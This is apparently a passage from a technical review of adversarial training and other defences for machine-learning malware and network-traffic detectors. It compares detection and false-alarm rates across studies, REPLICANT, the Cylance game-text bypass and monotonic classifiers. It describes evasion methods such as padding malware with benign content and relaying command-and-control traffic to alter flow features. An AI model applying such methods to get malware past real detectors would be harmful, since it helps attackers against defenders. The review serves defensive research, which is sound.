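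Because their false alarm rates differ by a factor of almost three, it is hard to compare the method that seems to have made the detector worse at catching ordinary malware with the one that seems to have made it better. Only one of the hardened networks, trained with a method called bit gradient ascent, had the same false alarm rate as the original. It caught 92.4% of unmodified malware, half a percentage point more than the original (19 files out of 3,800), so hardening did not reduce detection in this case. It also cut the success rate of the attack used in training from 99.7% to 7.6%.

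For the others, a rough estimate is possible under the earlier assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with detection rate $D$ and false alarm rate $F$ would then have, at another false alarm rate $F_0$, a detection rate of

$$D_0=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(D)-\Phi^{-1}(F)+\Phi^{-1}(F_0)\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The last column of the table applies this formula, with $F_0$ set to the false alarm rate of the undefended network. The table also includes results from Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*.

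| Data | Training | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Estimated detection at original false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (Al-Dujaili and colleagues) | Ordinary | 91.9% | 8.2% | 92% |
| | Partly random | 94.3% | 11.8% | 92% |
| | Bit gradient ascent | 92.4% | 8.2% | 92% |
| | Grosse's method | 86.0% | 4.3% | 92% |
| Android, Drebin (Li and Li) | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.32% | 96% |
| | Partly random | 97.3% | 2.45% | 88% |
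| | Mixture of attacks | 98.4% | 3.66% | 89% |
| Android, Androzoo (Li and Li) | Ordinary | 97.3% | 0.48% | 97% |
| | Partly random | 98.0% | 0.66% | 97% |
| | Mixture of attacks | 98.7% | 2.13% | 95% |

On the Windows files, all the differences in detection disappear. Hardening seems to have changed how readily the network flagged files, with little effect on how well it distinguished malicious files from harmless ones. If so, the defender could reverse the drop in detection under Grosse's method by lowering the threshold.

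Li and Li got results that look different. They used two collections of Android apps. Drebin, the older one, has 5,615 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps. The other, from the Androzoo archive, has 15,467 malicious and 91,295 harmless apps from late 2017. Their network had two hidden layers of 160 units. In their main method, they ran four attacks on each malicious app and trained on the altered version that raised the loss most.

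Training on adversarial samples cut the share of Drebin malware that the network missed from 3.7% to 1.6%, but it increased false alarms elevenfold, from 320 to 3,660 per 100,000 harmless apps. If the defender raised the threshold to get back to 320, detection would fall to about 89%, which is seven or eight points below the original network rather than the reported two points above it. At that raised threshold, an attacker retrying with new malware would need about 9 attempts on average to evade detection, compared with 27 before hardening and 63 at the published threshold.

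The size of this loss is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the score distributions at their extremes. Li and Li's test set contained about 8,500 harmless Drebin apps, so a rate of 0.32% corresponds to only about 27 false alarms. The same calculation gives a much smaller loss on Androzoo, and none for the partly random method. But that method also protected less: against Grosse's attack, it raised the detection of altered Androzoo malware from 23% to 39%, while the mixture raised it to 92%. When an attack made malware imitate harmless apps and kept the best of 30 attempts, the mixture caught only 23% of the imitations and the partly random method caught 3%.

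Many of Li and Li's altered apps may also have been unusable. They tested ten in an emulator and excluded two because the unaltered versions wouldn't run there either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three couldn't be installed. If many of the training examples were also unusable, adversarial training may have added false alarms to defend against malware that wouldn't work.

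### Other defences at McAfee

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) compared adversarial training with other defences at the antivirus company McAfee. The detector was a deep neural network that used how often each of 491 system calls appeared in program logs. The other defences included distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of definite labels. Feature squeezing, another defence, simplifies an input and rejects it if this changes the detector's output too much. A third, dimensionality reduction, keeps only a few combinations of features, here 19.

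| Defence | Unmodified malware detected | False alarm rate | Adversarial examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 3.6% | 30.4% |
| Adversarial training | 88.8% | 0.5% | 93.1% |
| Dimensionality reduction | 91.4% | 32.6% | 91.3% |
| Distillation | 57.3% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% |

Adversarial training did better on all three measures, so it would still do better at an equal false alarm rate. But Huang and colleagues also removed duplicates from the data, moved some of the test malware into the training set, and tested the hardened detector on a smaller collection. The original detector was trained on McAfee's own files and tested on files from VirusTotal, an online scanning service. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on files from the same source as the test files.

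The results are clearer for the defenses that failed. Distillation produced a detector that flagged malicious and harmless files equally often, which is no better than chance. Dimensionality reduction appears to improve detection, but at the original false alarm rate of 3.6% it would catch only about half of the malware, by the same estimate as before. Feature squeezing's 43.8% is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues list it as a true negative rate, so it may be the share of malware that the filter accepted as unaltered. Under either reading, the filter rejects 41% of harmless files, which is too many for any company to use it.

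Podschwadt and Takabi also found that distillation added no robustness. They compared four defences on Android malware and concluded that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

### What decides whether the training works

These studies differ in their data, features, models and attacks, so comparing them can't show which factors made the drawbacks of adversarial training larger in some studies than in others. Bostani and colleagues built a testing framework called Rubik to vary these factors separately. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months, and estimated that testing every combination would have required nearly 27,000 detectors.

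They measured performance on unmodified apps with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious apps detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of malicious apps missed. This combines both errors in one number, so it doesn't show which of them has changed. If a tenth of apps are malicious, a detector with an F1 score of 75% might catch 60% of malware with no false alarms, or 95% with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. In Li and Li's main experiment on Drebin, the F1 score fell from 96.9% to 87.2% even though the network caught more malware, because false alarms rose so much. A fall in F1 is therefore not necessarily a loss of detection at the published threshold, and F1 alone can't tell us the detection rate at an equal false alarm rate.

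The table shows F1 scores for three kinds of detector. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The unrealistic attack, projected gradient descent, alters the feature list directly, while the realistic one makes only changes that are possible in a working app. The table lists each detector with two feature sets: Drebin's, which is large and mostly zeros, and RAMDA's, which is smaller and denser.

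| Detector and features | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 86.1% | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| Deep network, Drebin | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 77.5% |
| Deep network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |

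The deep network lost little or nothing in any version, while the linear model lost 13.5 points in one case and 19.5 in another. This makes sense because a linear model can reduce a misleading feature's influence only by lowering its weight in every program, while a deep network can treat it differently depending on which other features are present. Bostani and colleagues also suggest that a linear model can lose its earlier adjustments as it adapts to new adversarial examples.

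With realistic alterations, even the linear model lost no more than a point. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible feature lists make malicious and harmless apps appear to overlap where real ones don't, so training the detector to handle inputs it will never receive makes it less accurate on real apps.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that adversarial training can cause little loss of accuracy, this time for detectors that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of chosen features. Lucas and colleagues made realistic attacks fast enough to use in training. According to Bostani and colleagues, training on these attacks preserved accuracy on unmodified files, while training on unrealistic ones reduced it significantly. However, the realistic attacks put some of their added bytes in parts of the file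 that never run, and a defender might discard those bytes before classification.

As the share of adversarial examples in the training data rose, the linear model became more robust but lost much of its F1 score, while the deep network lost little and often became more robust. So the limit of about 100 examples that Grosse and colleagues found doesn't seem to apply generally. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and F1 score.

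To compare the gains in robustness, they adjusted for how robust each detector was to begin with. If robust accuracy is $R_v$ percent before hardening and $R_h$ percent after it, the relative gain is

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

A detector that goes from 40% to 70% has made half the possible improvement. Gains were often larger with RAMDA's features than with Drebin's, probably because RAMDA's feature space is smaller, so the attack used in training can cover more of it.

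Training on realistic attacks had little downside, but the protection could be narrow. With Drebin features, a deep network trained on one realistic attack gained 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against another, EvadeDroid. Training on an unrealistic attack protected more broadly, with gains of 59.3% against the first attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. Protection carried over best when the later attack altered the same features as the one used in training.

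### REPLICANT and a stronger training attack

The best evidence on how to choose the training attack comes from REPLICANT, which McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026. Earlier attacks searched for a new set of changes for each malicious app. REPLICANT instead uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to learn a general strategy for what to change and when to test the modified app on the detector. In its standard form, it trains on a substitute detector and receives only verdicts from the real one.

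McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT on seven Android detectors, using 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Within 20 queries, REPLICANT got 78.8% of malware through, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack, APG. Both attacks could make the same changes to an app, so the difference comes from strategy.

Each round of hardening trained a new REPLICANT attacker against the detector, added all the successful adversarial examples to the training data, and retrained the detector. This was done for 15 rounds, and the same procedure was run with APG for comparison. The hardened detectors were then tested against attackers that had full access to them. The table shows the average share of malware that evaded detection.

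| Attack in the test | Detectors hardened with REPLICANT | Detectors hardened with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| APG | 16.3% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT gave better protection than training on APG, even against APG's own attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's attacks. APG makes whichever change looks best at each step, so it explores few ways to evade a detector, while REPLICANT tries many as it learns.

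REPLICANT, the stronger training, also lowered the average F1 score more in the first month of testing, by 5.6 points compared with 3.1 for APG. The next table gives the results of REPLICANT training for each detector. The three-year figure is an average over time for detectors that received no further updates.

| Detector | First-month F1, before and after | Three-year F1, before and after | Malware that REPLICANT got through after hardening |
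|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 → 73.7 | 25.8 → 25.0 | 9.8% |
| SecSVM, a more robust linear model | 78.7 → 60.8 | 24.7 → 32.2 | 8.9% |
| Random forest, a group of decision trees | 83.3 → 81.8 | 23.5 → 31.8 | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 79.4 → 80.1 | 24.7 → 29.0 | 7.2% |
| RAMDA, a neural network | 80.9 → 79.6 | 23.9 → 28.5 | 16.0% |
| HCC, a neural network | 82.3 → 81.7 | 28.6 → 26.3 | 18.2% |
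| DRMD, a network trained by reinforcement learning | 76.8 → 65.9 | 36.0 → 33.8 | 7.6% |
| Mean | 80.4 → 74.8 | 26.7 → 29.5 | 9.9% |

Four of the seven detectors did better over three years after hardening, and the mean score rose by 2.8 points. McFadden and colleagues think the adversarial examples acted as extra varieties of malware, which helped most of the detectors recognise later samples. Drift had a much larger effect than hardening. The average F1 score was about 80% in the first month and below 30% over three years, with or without hardening.

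These F1 scores don't show how many unmodified malicious apps the detectors missed, which could matter more than the evasion results. McFadden and colleagues put the misclassification rate for 2022 malware at 63.8%, without anyone trying to fool the detectors. If that is typical of a single detector, an attacker with a supply of new malware needs fewer than two attempts on average to get one past it, while REPLICANT takes 7.4 queries. They measured evasion only on malware that every detector had caught, so the evasion rates leave out this route, which hardening could have made easier or harder.

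### New code fragments and monthly updates

REPLICANT's protection also depends on the attacker having the same code fragments as the defender. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available fragments. An attacker with the same half got 8.7% of malware through. When the attacker had all the fragments, this rose to 91.3%, only slightly below the 96.1% for detectors hardened with APG. A defender would have to keep adding new fragments to the training as attackers found them.

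Regular updates restored much of the performance lost to drift. Each month, McFadden and colleagues labelled the 400 apps that a detector classified with the least confidence and retrained the detector with them. The table compares the results over three years.

| Method | Three-year F1 | Malware that REPLICANT got through |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
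| Hardening once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Hardening reduced the F1 score by less than a point when the updates included new adversarial examples. The evasion rates are too low, though, because the attackers kept the strategy they had learned at the start. In the earlier test, an attacker who had studied the hardened detectors got 9.9% of malware past them, compared with 0.1% in this one.

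### When detection falls

Linear detectors are the most likely to lose accuracy. In the REPLICANT experiments, the two linear models account for about two-thirds of the average first-month fall in F1, which agrees with Rubik's results. More flexible models usually avoid most of the loss, but DRMD, a neural network, lost 10.9 points. A larger loss does not reliably bring more protection. SecSVM lost 17.9 points and let through 8.9% of adversarial malware, while the random forest lost 1.5 points and let through 1.9%.

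The risk is even greater when a linear detector trains on many large alterations that no working program could contain. A flexible model trained on realistic alterations should lose little accuracy, though it may need a wide variety of them to resist a new attacker.

Even a flexible model may lose detection if the defender can't accept more false alarms. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' network already flagged 8.2% of harmless files before hardening, and at that rate hardening doesn't seem to have reduced detection. Li and Li's network flagged only 0.32% of harmless Drebin apps, and keeping that rate after hardening would have lowered detection by an estimated seven or eight points. Since harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on most computers, a detector in practical use has to operate at the lower rate or below it.

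## Network traffic detectors hardened against the wrong attack

Malware usually has to contact a server that its operators control, to receive orders or send back stolen data. Hoffman used a detector of this command-and-control traffic as his example of one that hardening may make worse at its ordinary job. He took it from *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo and Morla, 2020). The paper's experiments support his summary, but the hardened detectors did only modestly worse on unaltered traffic. They failed far more often when they faced a different attack from the one used in training.

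### A detector of command-and-control traffic

Encryption hides what the malware and its server send each other, so Novo and Morla's detector instead reads each connection's flow, a summary of 86 numbers such as the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. The data came from 508 public recordings of malware infections, dated 2016 to 2019, which contained 20,747 encrypted flows. Novo and Morla labelled 7,672 of these malicious because the server's security certificate was on a public blacklist, and treated the rest as normal. They kept all the malicious flows and an equal number of normal ones, set aside a fifth for testing, and trained a neural network with three hidden layers.

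This detector missed 2.7% of malicious flows and flagged 7.3% of normal ones. At that rate, a million normal flows on a real network would produce 73,000 false alarms, too many to review. The normal flows came from the same recordings as the malicious ones, so an ordinary office network might give quite different results.

Novo and Morla assumed that an attacker would not rewrite the malware, but could relay its traffic through another program. The relay can keep a connection open longer or add packets to it. It can't make the connection shorter or remove packets the malware needs, so the duration and the counts can only go up. To see how much this matters, they ran the fast gradient sign method with different degrees of freedom, moving each permitted feature by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

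| What the attack may change | Malicious flows missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| All features, up or down | 95.0% |
| Duration, up or down | 58.8% |
| Duration, up only | 35.5% |
| Duration, up only, in the recorded packets | 26.1% |

For the last row, Novo and Morla changed the recordings themselves and recalculated all the features. They think the attack became weaker because delaying packets also changed features it was not meant to change. But when they used a cruder attack that requires no knowledge of the detector, multiplying each flow's duration by 100, the detector missed 91.9% of them. This might have a drawback for the attacker, since malware that holds its connections open for so long may contact its server less often.

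### The cost on unmodified traffic

Novo and Morla hardened the detector by retraining it on the original data plus adversarial flows, separately for each of 13 attacks. All the hardened detectors did worse than the original on unmodified traffic, though none missed more than 6% of malicious flows. Accuracy fell from 95% but remained at least 91%, and precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 92.7% but remained at least 86%.

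A change of threshold does not explain these losses, because a detector that had only become more reluctant to raise alarms would normally have gained precision. In the worst case the limits allow, a hardened detector would miss 6% of malicious flows and flag 12% of normal ones. By the bell-curve estimate used for the malware detectors, it would catch about 90% of malicious flows at the original false alarm rate, compared with 97.3% before hardening.

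Some of the difference may be chance. In a later experiment, Novo and Morla trained a detector twice on the original data plus one round of adversarial flows, and the two versions missed 5.1% and 3.3% of unmodified malicious flows. That 1.8-point gap is more than half the largest loss they attribute to hardening. Still, chance alone is unlikely to have made all 13 detectors worse.

Extra misses also matter less for network traffic than for malware files. Malware has to keep contacting its server, so the defender gets repeated chances to detect it, and a single flagged connection may expose the infected computer. This advantage shrinks if the malware's connections all look alike.

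The later experiment attacked and retrained the detector five times, with three ways of choosing the training data. In one version, each round's adversarial flows replaced the malicious flows from the round before. After two rounds, this detector missed 99.8% of the original malicious flows, and after three it missed all of them. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature it is allowed to change by a full step, so the training data no longer included any malicious flows that were unaltered or only slightly altered.

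Keeping the original malicious flows in the training data prevented this collapse. When Novo and Morla also kept the adversarial flows from every earlier round, the detector missed between 3.1% and 8.3% of unmodified malicious flows, with no steady trend. A new attack on the detector got 99.5% of malicious flows through after one round of hardening, but only 3.0% after four.

### Training on traffic that nobody can send

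Those five rounds used the attack that changes all features in either direction, which the relay could not carry out. The next table shows how well training on that attack protected against attacks that Novo and Morla considered possible, measured by the share of altered malicious flows that each detector missed. The "core" features are mostly packet and byte counts, with some timings. The last two columns are for detectors trained on increases only.

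| Attack on the detector | Not hardened | Trained on all features | Trained on duration, packets and bytes | Trained on core features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration raised by up to 0.3 | 35.5% | 36.1% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| Duration × 20 | 78.6% | 84.6% | 1.2% | 78.8% |
| Duration × 100 | 91.9% | 97.6% | 0.4% | 97.4% |
| Duration, packets and bytes raised | 58.9% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Core features raised | 83.7% | 54.4% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
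| Core features raised, server side only | 86.1% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 5.0% |

Training on all features reduced the misses to 0.1% for the impossible attack. It also gave some protection against two of the attacks in the table, but it made the detector easier to fool by multiplying the duration or by changing only the server's side of the traffic. A defender who judged the detector by the attack used in training would have thought it almost perfect.

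Training on realistic attacks could fail in the same way. The detector trained on increases in duration, packets and bytes resisted all the duration attacks. But when the attacker changed the server's side of the flow, it missed 96.9% of flows, more than the original detector did. Hoffman writes in a note that hardening a model against one kind of deception sometimes makes it more vulnerable to others, and several entries in this table are examples.

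Impossible training data can do harm because the features of network traffic depend on each other. If a computer opens 10 connections and sends 1,000 bytes over each, it sends 10,000 bytes in total. An attack that treats these three numbers as independent might raise only the total, to 13,000, creating a record that no real traffic could produce. To classify such a record correctly, the detector may learn to rely less on a feature that real attackers cannot forge. Novo and Morla's features include timings from the start of a connection, which their relay can't control. If training examples change these timings anyway, the detector may lose useful information without becoming more secure.

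Impossible records are common in this kind of research. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Grini, Taheri and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on malicious records from NSL-KDD, a widely used intrusion-detection dataset. They then checked whether the altered records were consistent, for example whether each had exactly one protocol and a service that runs on it. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the altered records failed. When the invalid records were discarded, most of the attacks became 52% to 99.8% less effective. The true share of impossible records may be higher, because a record can pass these checks and still describe traffic that no attacker could produce.

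### When unrealistic training is enough

Realistic attacks are slow to run, so Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether fast, unrealistic ones could replace them in three domains, giving each attack the same number of training examples:

- **Text.** The classifiers sorted film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one inserted or changed letters. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the misspelt texts, but only 7.3% of those with synonyms.
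- **Botnet traffic.** The detectors looked for three families of malware that let an operator control many infected computers. The realistic attack kept related traffic features consistent. The unrealistic one was projected gradient descent, and none of its results obeyed the known constraints.
- **Windows malware.** The realistic attack modified actual programs and ran them to check that they still worked. The unrealistic one, also projected gradient descent, changed only the feature list.

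The table gives scores on unmodified inputs and under the realistic attack. Each cell lists the scores of the original model, the model trained on the unrealistic attack and the model trained on the realistic attack, in that order. The scores are accuracies in percent, except those for unmodified botnet traffic, which are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 100 means that every malicious flow scores higher than every harmless one, and 50 is no better than guessing.

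| Task | Unmodified inputs | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.7 / 83.4 / 80.5 | 5.5 / 9.3 / 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 81.0 / 77.1 / 78.5 | 11.6 / 19.2 / 43.2 |
| News stories | 89.6 / 89.8 / 89.9 | 16.1 / 17.3 / 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 97.5 / 97.3 / 96.6 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 63.5 / 63.5 / 59.6 | 84.9 / 100 / 100 |
| Virut botnet | 80.0 / 78.8 / 71.9 | 70.8 / 100 / 100 |
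| Windows malware | 90.6 / 90.6 / 91.2 | 76.3 / 76.8 / 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave full protection for botnets, some for text and almost none for Windows malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried four times as many of these examples for text and malware, but neither detector became as robust as with realistic training. Obeying the constraints they had identified on the malware features was not enough either. Training on examples that met all of them left the detector slightly less robust than before (75.8%).

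They explain the differences by comparing the changes that the attacks make. The first measure is direction. If two attacks change the same input, the cosine similarity of the changes is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second is size, which they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|}{\|x^{nn}-x\|}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unmodified input that the classifier correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants. For Windows malware, the realistic and unrealistic changes had a similarity of 0.39, and aggressiveness was 42.26 for the realistic changes and 0.02 for the unrealistic ones. The unrealistic training examples were therefore far from the programs that the detector had to catch. For botnets, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks changed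 the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

Similarity in direction and size doesn't fully explain the protection. The text attacks were about as similar in direction as the botnet attacks (0.89 and 0.92) and even closer in size, but training on misspellings gave much less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of examples the synonym attack produced. For botnets, the shared feature may have mattered most, because a detector that learns to withstand changes to one feature can resist any attack that depends on it.

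The botnet results also show that training on impossible examples does not always harm a detector more than training on realistic ones. Realistic training reduced AUC by 0.9, 3.9 and 8.1 points for the three families, while unrealistic training reduced it by at most 1.2. One possible reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped the unrealistic attack as soon as it fooled the detector, a variant designed to preserve ordinary accuracy. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so these figures don't show how many unmodified attacks the detectors missed. It is also possible that the Rbot detector, whose AUC was close to that of guessing, resisted the attack by flagging nearly everything.

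In Android malware, Bostani and colleagues found that training on unrealistic examples sometimes protected more broadly than training on realistic ones, and McFadden and colleagues found large differences even between two realistic attacks. A defender therefore has to test a hardened detector against attacks it was not trained on. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest trying a small number of unrealistic examples first, since adding more is unlikely to help if those do not.

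### Detection before and after hardening in recent studies

Few intrusion-detection studies report how many unmodified attacks a detector catches both before and after hardening. More report overall accuracy, which does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), for example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified network traffic from 74% to 73%. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that adversarial training cut the average evasion success rate from 56% to 25%, but this figure covers only altered attacks.

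The effect can also vary between detectors and between kinds of attack. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial training considerably changed the precision and recall of detectors for industrial device networks on unmodified data for several classes of traffic. The F1 score for ransomware rose by 1%, but one detector's accuracy fell to about 52% when only 5% of the samples were adversarial.

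Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) report both precision and recall (the detection rate) in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, and their results are more encouraging. Their detector uses the pattern of connections between computers as well as the features of each flow. An attacker who controls one computer can disguise its place in this pattern by making ordinary connections to other machines, so real traffic can carry out this attack. To prepare the detector, Galli and colleagues took harmless flows, reassigned them to computers with few connections, and continued training with these flows labelled harmless. The traffic features stayed the same, so the flows remained valid.

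On CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, hardening raised the average detection rate for unmodified attacks from 94.0% to 95.3%, while precision fell from 98.0% to 97.4%. On TON-IoT, which covers attacks on connected devices, detection rose from 99.2% to 99.7% and precision fell from 99.5% to 99.3%. For one botnet, Menti, hardening raised the average share of malicious flows detected from 2.7% to 92.6% when the attacker added ordinary connections.

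Part of the gain on unmodified attacks came from flagging more traffic. For the Virut botnet, detection rose from 91.3% to 94.4%, but precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. With ten harmless flows for every malicious one, this means the false alarm rate rose from about 0.20% to 0.53%. At the original false alarm rate, the hardened detector would catch about 90% of Virut traffic by the bell-curve estimate, slightly less than before. For Neris the improvement was real, because detection rose from 82.1% to 83.6% and precision also rose. Galli and colleagues' method therefore seems to have caused little or no loss on unmodified traffic, while greatly improving detection of some altered attacks.

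Attackers can also switch to a kind of attack missing from the training data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four ordinary detectors and set each to a false alarm rate of 1%. He altered known attacks by changing only features that an attacker could control, and the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them under the strongest alterations of realistic size. He then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on unaltered attacks from that family. The average detection rate fell to 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for another model built from decision trees, and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks.

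## Malware detectors that cannot be swayed by harmless content

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber got most of its malware samples past CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product, by adding text from a computer game. CylancePROTECT scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The firm's report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), describes a password-stealing tool that scored −852 on its own and 999 with the game's text added, and still worked. Of 384 malicious files, 88.5% passed as harmless after similar treatment.

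The researchers got the idea from a mechanism that Cylance had probably built to correct false alarms. It compared each file with a few dozen known families of programs, including the game, and could overrule the main model's score. The main model calculated that score from about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text inside the file. Disguising malware as the game to make the mechanism overrule the score was impractical, because the malware would have had to match the game on thousands of features. But the researchers suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main model to classify the game correctly. The model might then have learned to treat the game's text, which anyone can add to a file, as evidence that a file was harmless.

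Skylight was guessing about this history, but the bias it predicted was real. Other detectors can have the same weakness. Evidence that a program is harmless prevents false alarms by outweighing the program's suspicious features. If an attacker can copy that evidence into malware, it outweighs the malware's suspicious features too.

Cylance released a patch within three days. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In Cylance's own tests, the bypass had worked 50% of the time, and SC Media reported that the company disputed the label "universal bypass". CERT expected that attackers could still use the remaining features for similar tricks, and advised customers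 to add other layers of detection. In September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

### Why padding fails against a monotonic classifier

A monotonic classifier prevents this kind of attack by design. Let $f(x)$ be the malice score of a file with feature list $x$, where a higher score means more malicious. The classifier is monotonic if

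$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

where $x \le x'$ means that no feature is lower in $x'$ than in $x$. An attacker who can only add features can therefore never lower the score.

Suppose a detector looks for three features. Reading saved passwords adds 3 points to a file's score, contacting a remote server adds 2, and containing a certain game's text subtracts 4. The detector flags any file that scores 4 or more. A monotonic version can't subtract points, so it gives the game's text 0 points.

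| File | Reads passwords | Contacts a server | Contains game text | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| Padded malware | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| The game itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |

Padding gets the malware past the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one. However, the monotonic detector also flags the game. Raising the threshold above 5 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then miss the malware even without padding. No detector limited to these three features could distinguish the game from the padded malware, because both have the same values for all three.

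Evidence of harmlessness can still count if attackers can't forge it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) includes features that are 1 when a program lacks a particular trusted company's digital signature and 0 when it has one. Malware authors can easily remove a signature, which raises the program's malware score, but should find it very hard to obtain one. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in their data and no malicious ones. This caution seems justified, since Microsoft reports that criminals have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates.

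### Detection with and without the constraint

Incer and colleagues worked with more than 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. They sorted the features by how easily an attacker could change them and in which direction, and dropped those that were easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. Both the ordinary and the monotonic detector used boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. For each of five dates, the researchers trained the detectors on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000.

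On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on the date. Some of it may be due to the monotonic detector using fewer features than the ordinary one, which used all 200,000. An attacker who keeps submitting new, unpadded malware would need about four attempts on average to get past the ordinary detector and fewer than three to get past the monotonic one. Incer and colleagues did not test the monotonic detector against padded malware, since its resistance to padding follows from the definition.

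Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did run such attacks. They constrained several models by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The malware detectors included MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and N-Gram, which looks for particular six-byte sequences. They trained the detectors on two million files and tested them on 80,000. They also constrained two spam filters that attackers could fool by adding a few words typical of ordinary email. The filters were trained on public email collections from 2006 and 2007. The table shows each model before and after the constraint.

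| Model | Unmodified attacks detected | Padded attacks that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% → 88.8% | 95.4% → 0.6% |
| N-Gram | 98.7% → 88.5% | 100% → 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 99.3% → 82.0% | 100% → 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 99.9% → 94.0% | 100% → 0% |

Fleshman and colleagues consider the loss of detection acceptable because antivirus makers would rather miss some malware than block harmless files. But the constraint doesn't seem to have reduced false alarms. If half the test files were malicious, as the published figures roughly imply, MalConv flagged about 9% of harmless files both with and without the constraint, and N-Gram about 8%. At a more practical false-alarm rate of 1%, the bell-curve estimate suggests a larger loss, with detection falling from about 82% to 59% for MalConv and from about 90% to 60% for N-Gram. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate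 a long way from the measured rates.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector would flag without padding. It offers no protection against the 38% of malware that Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector missed on average, or against an attacker who corrupts the training data.

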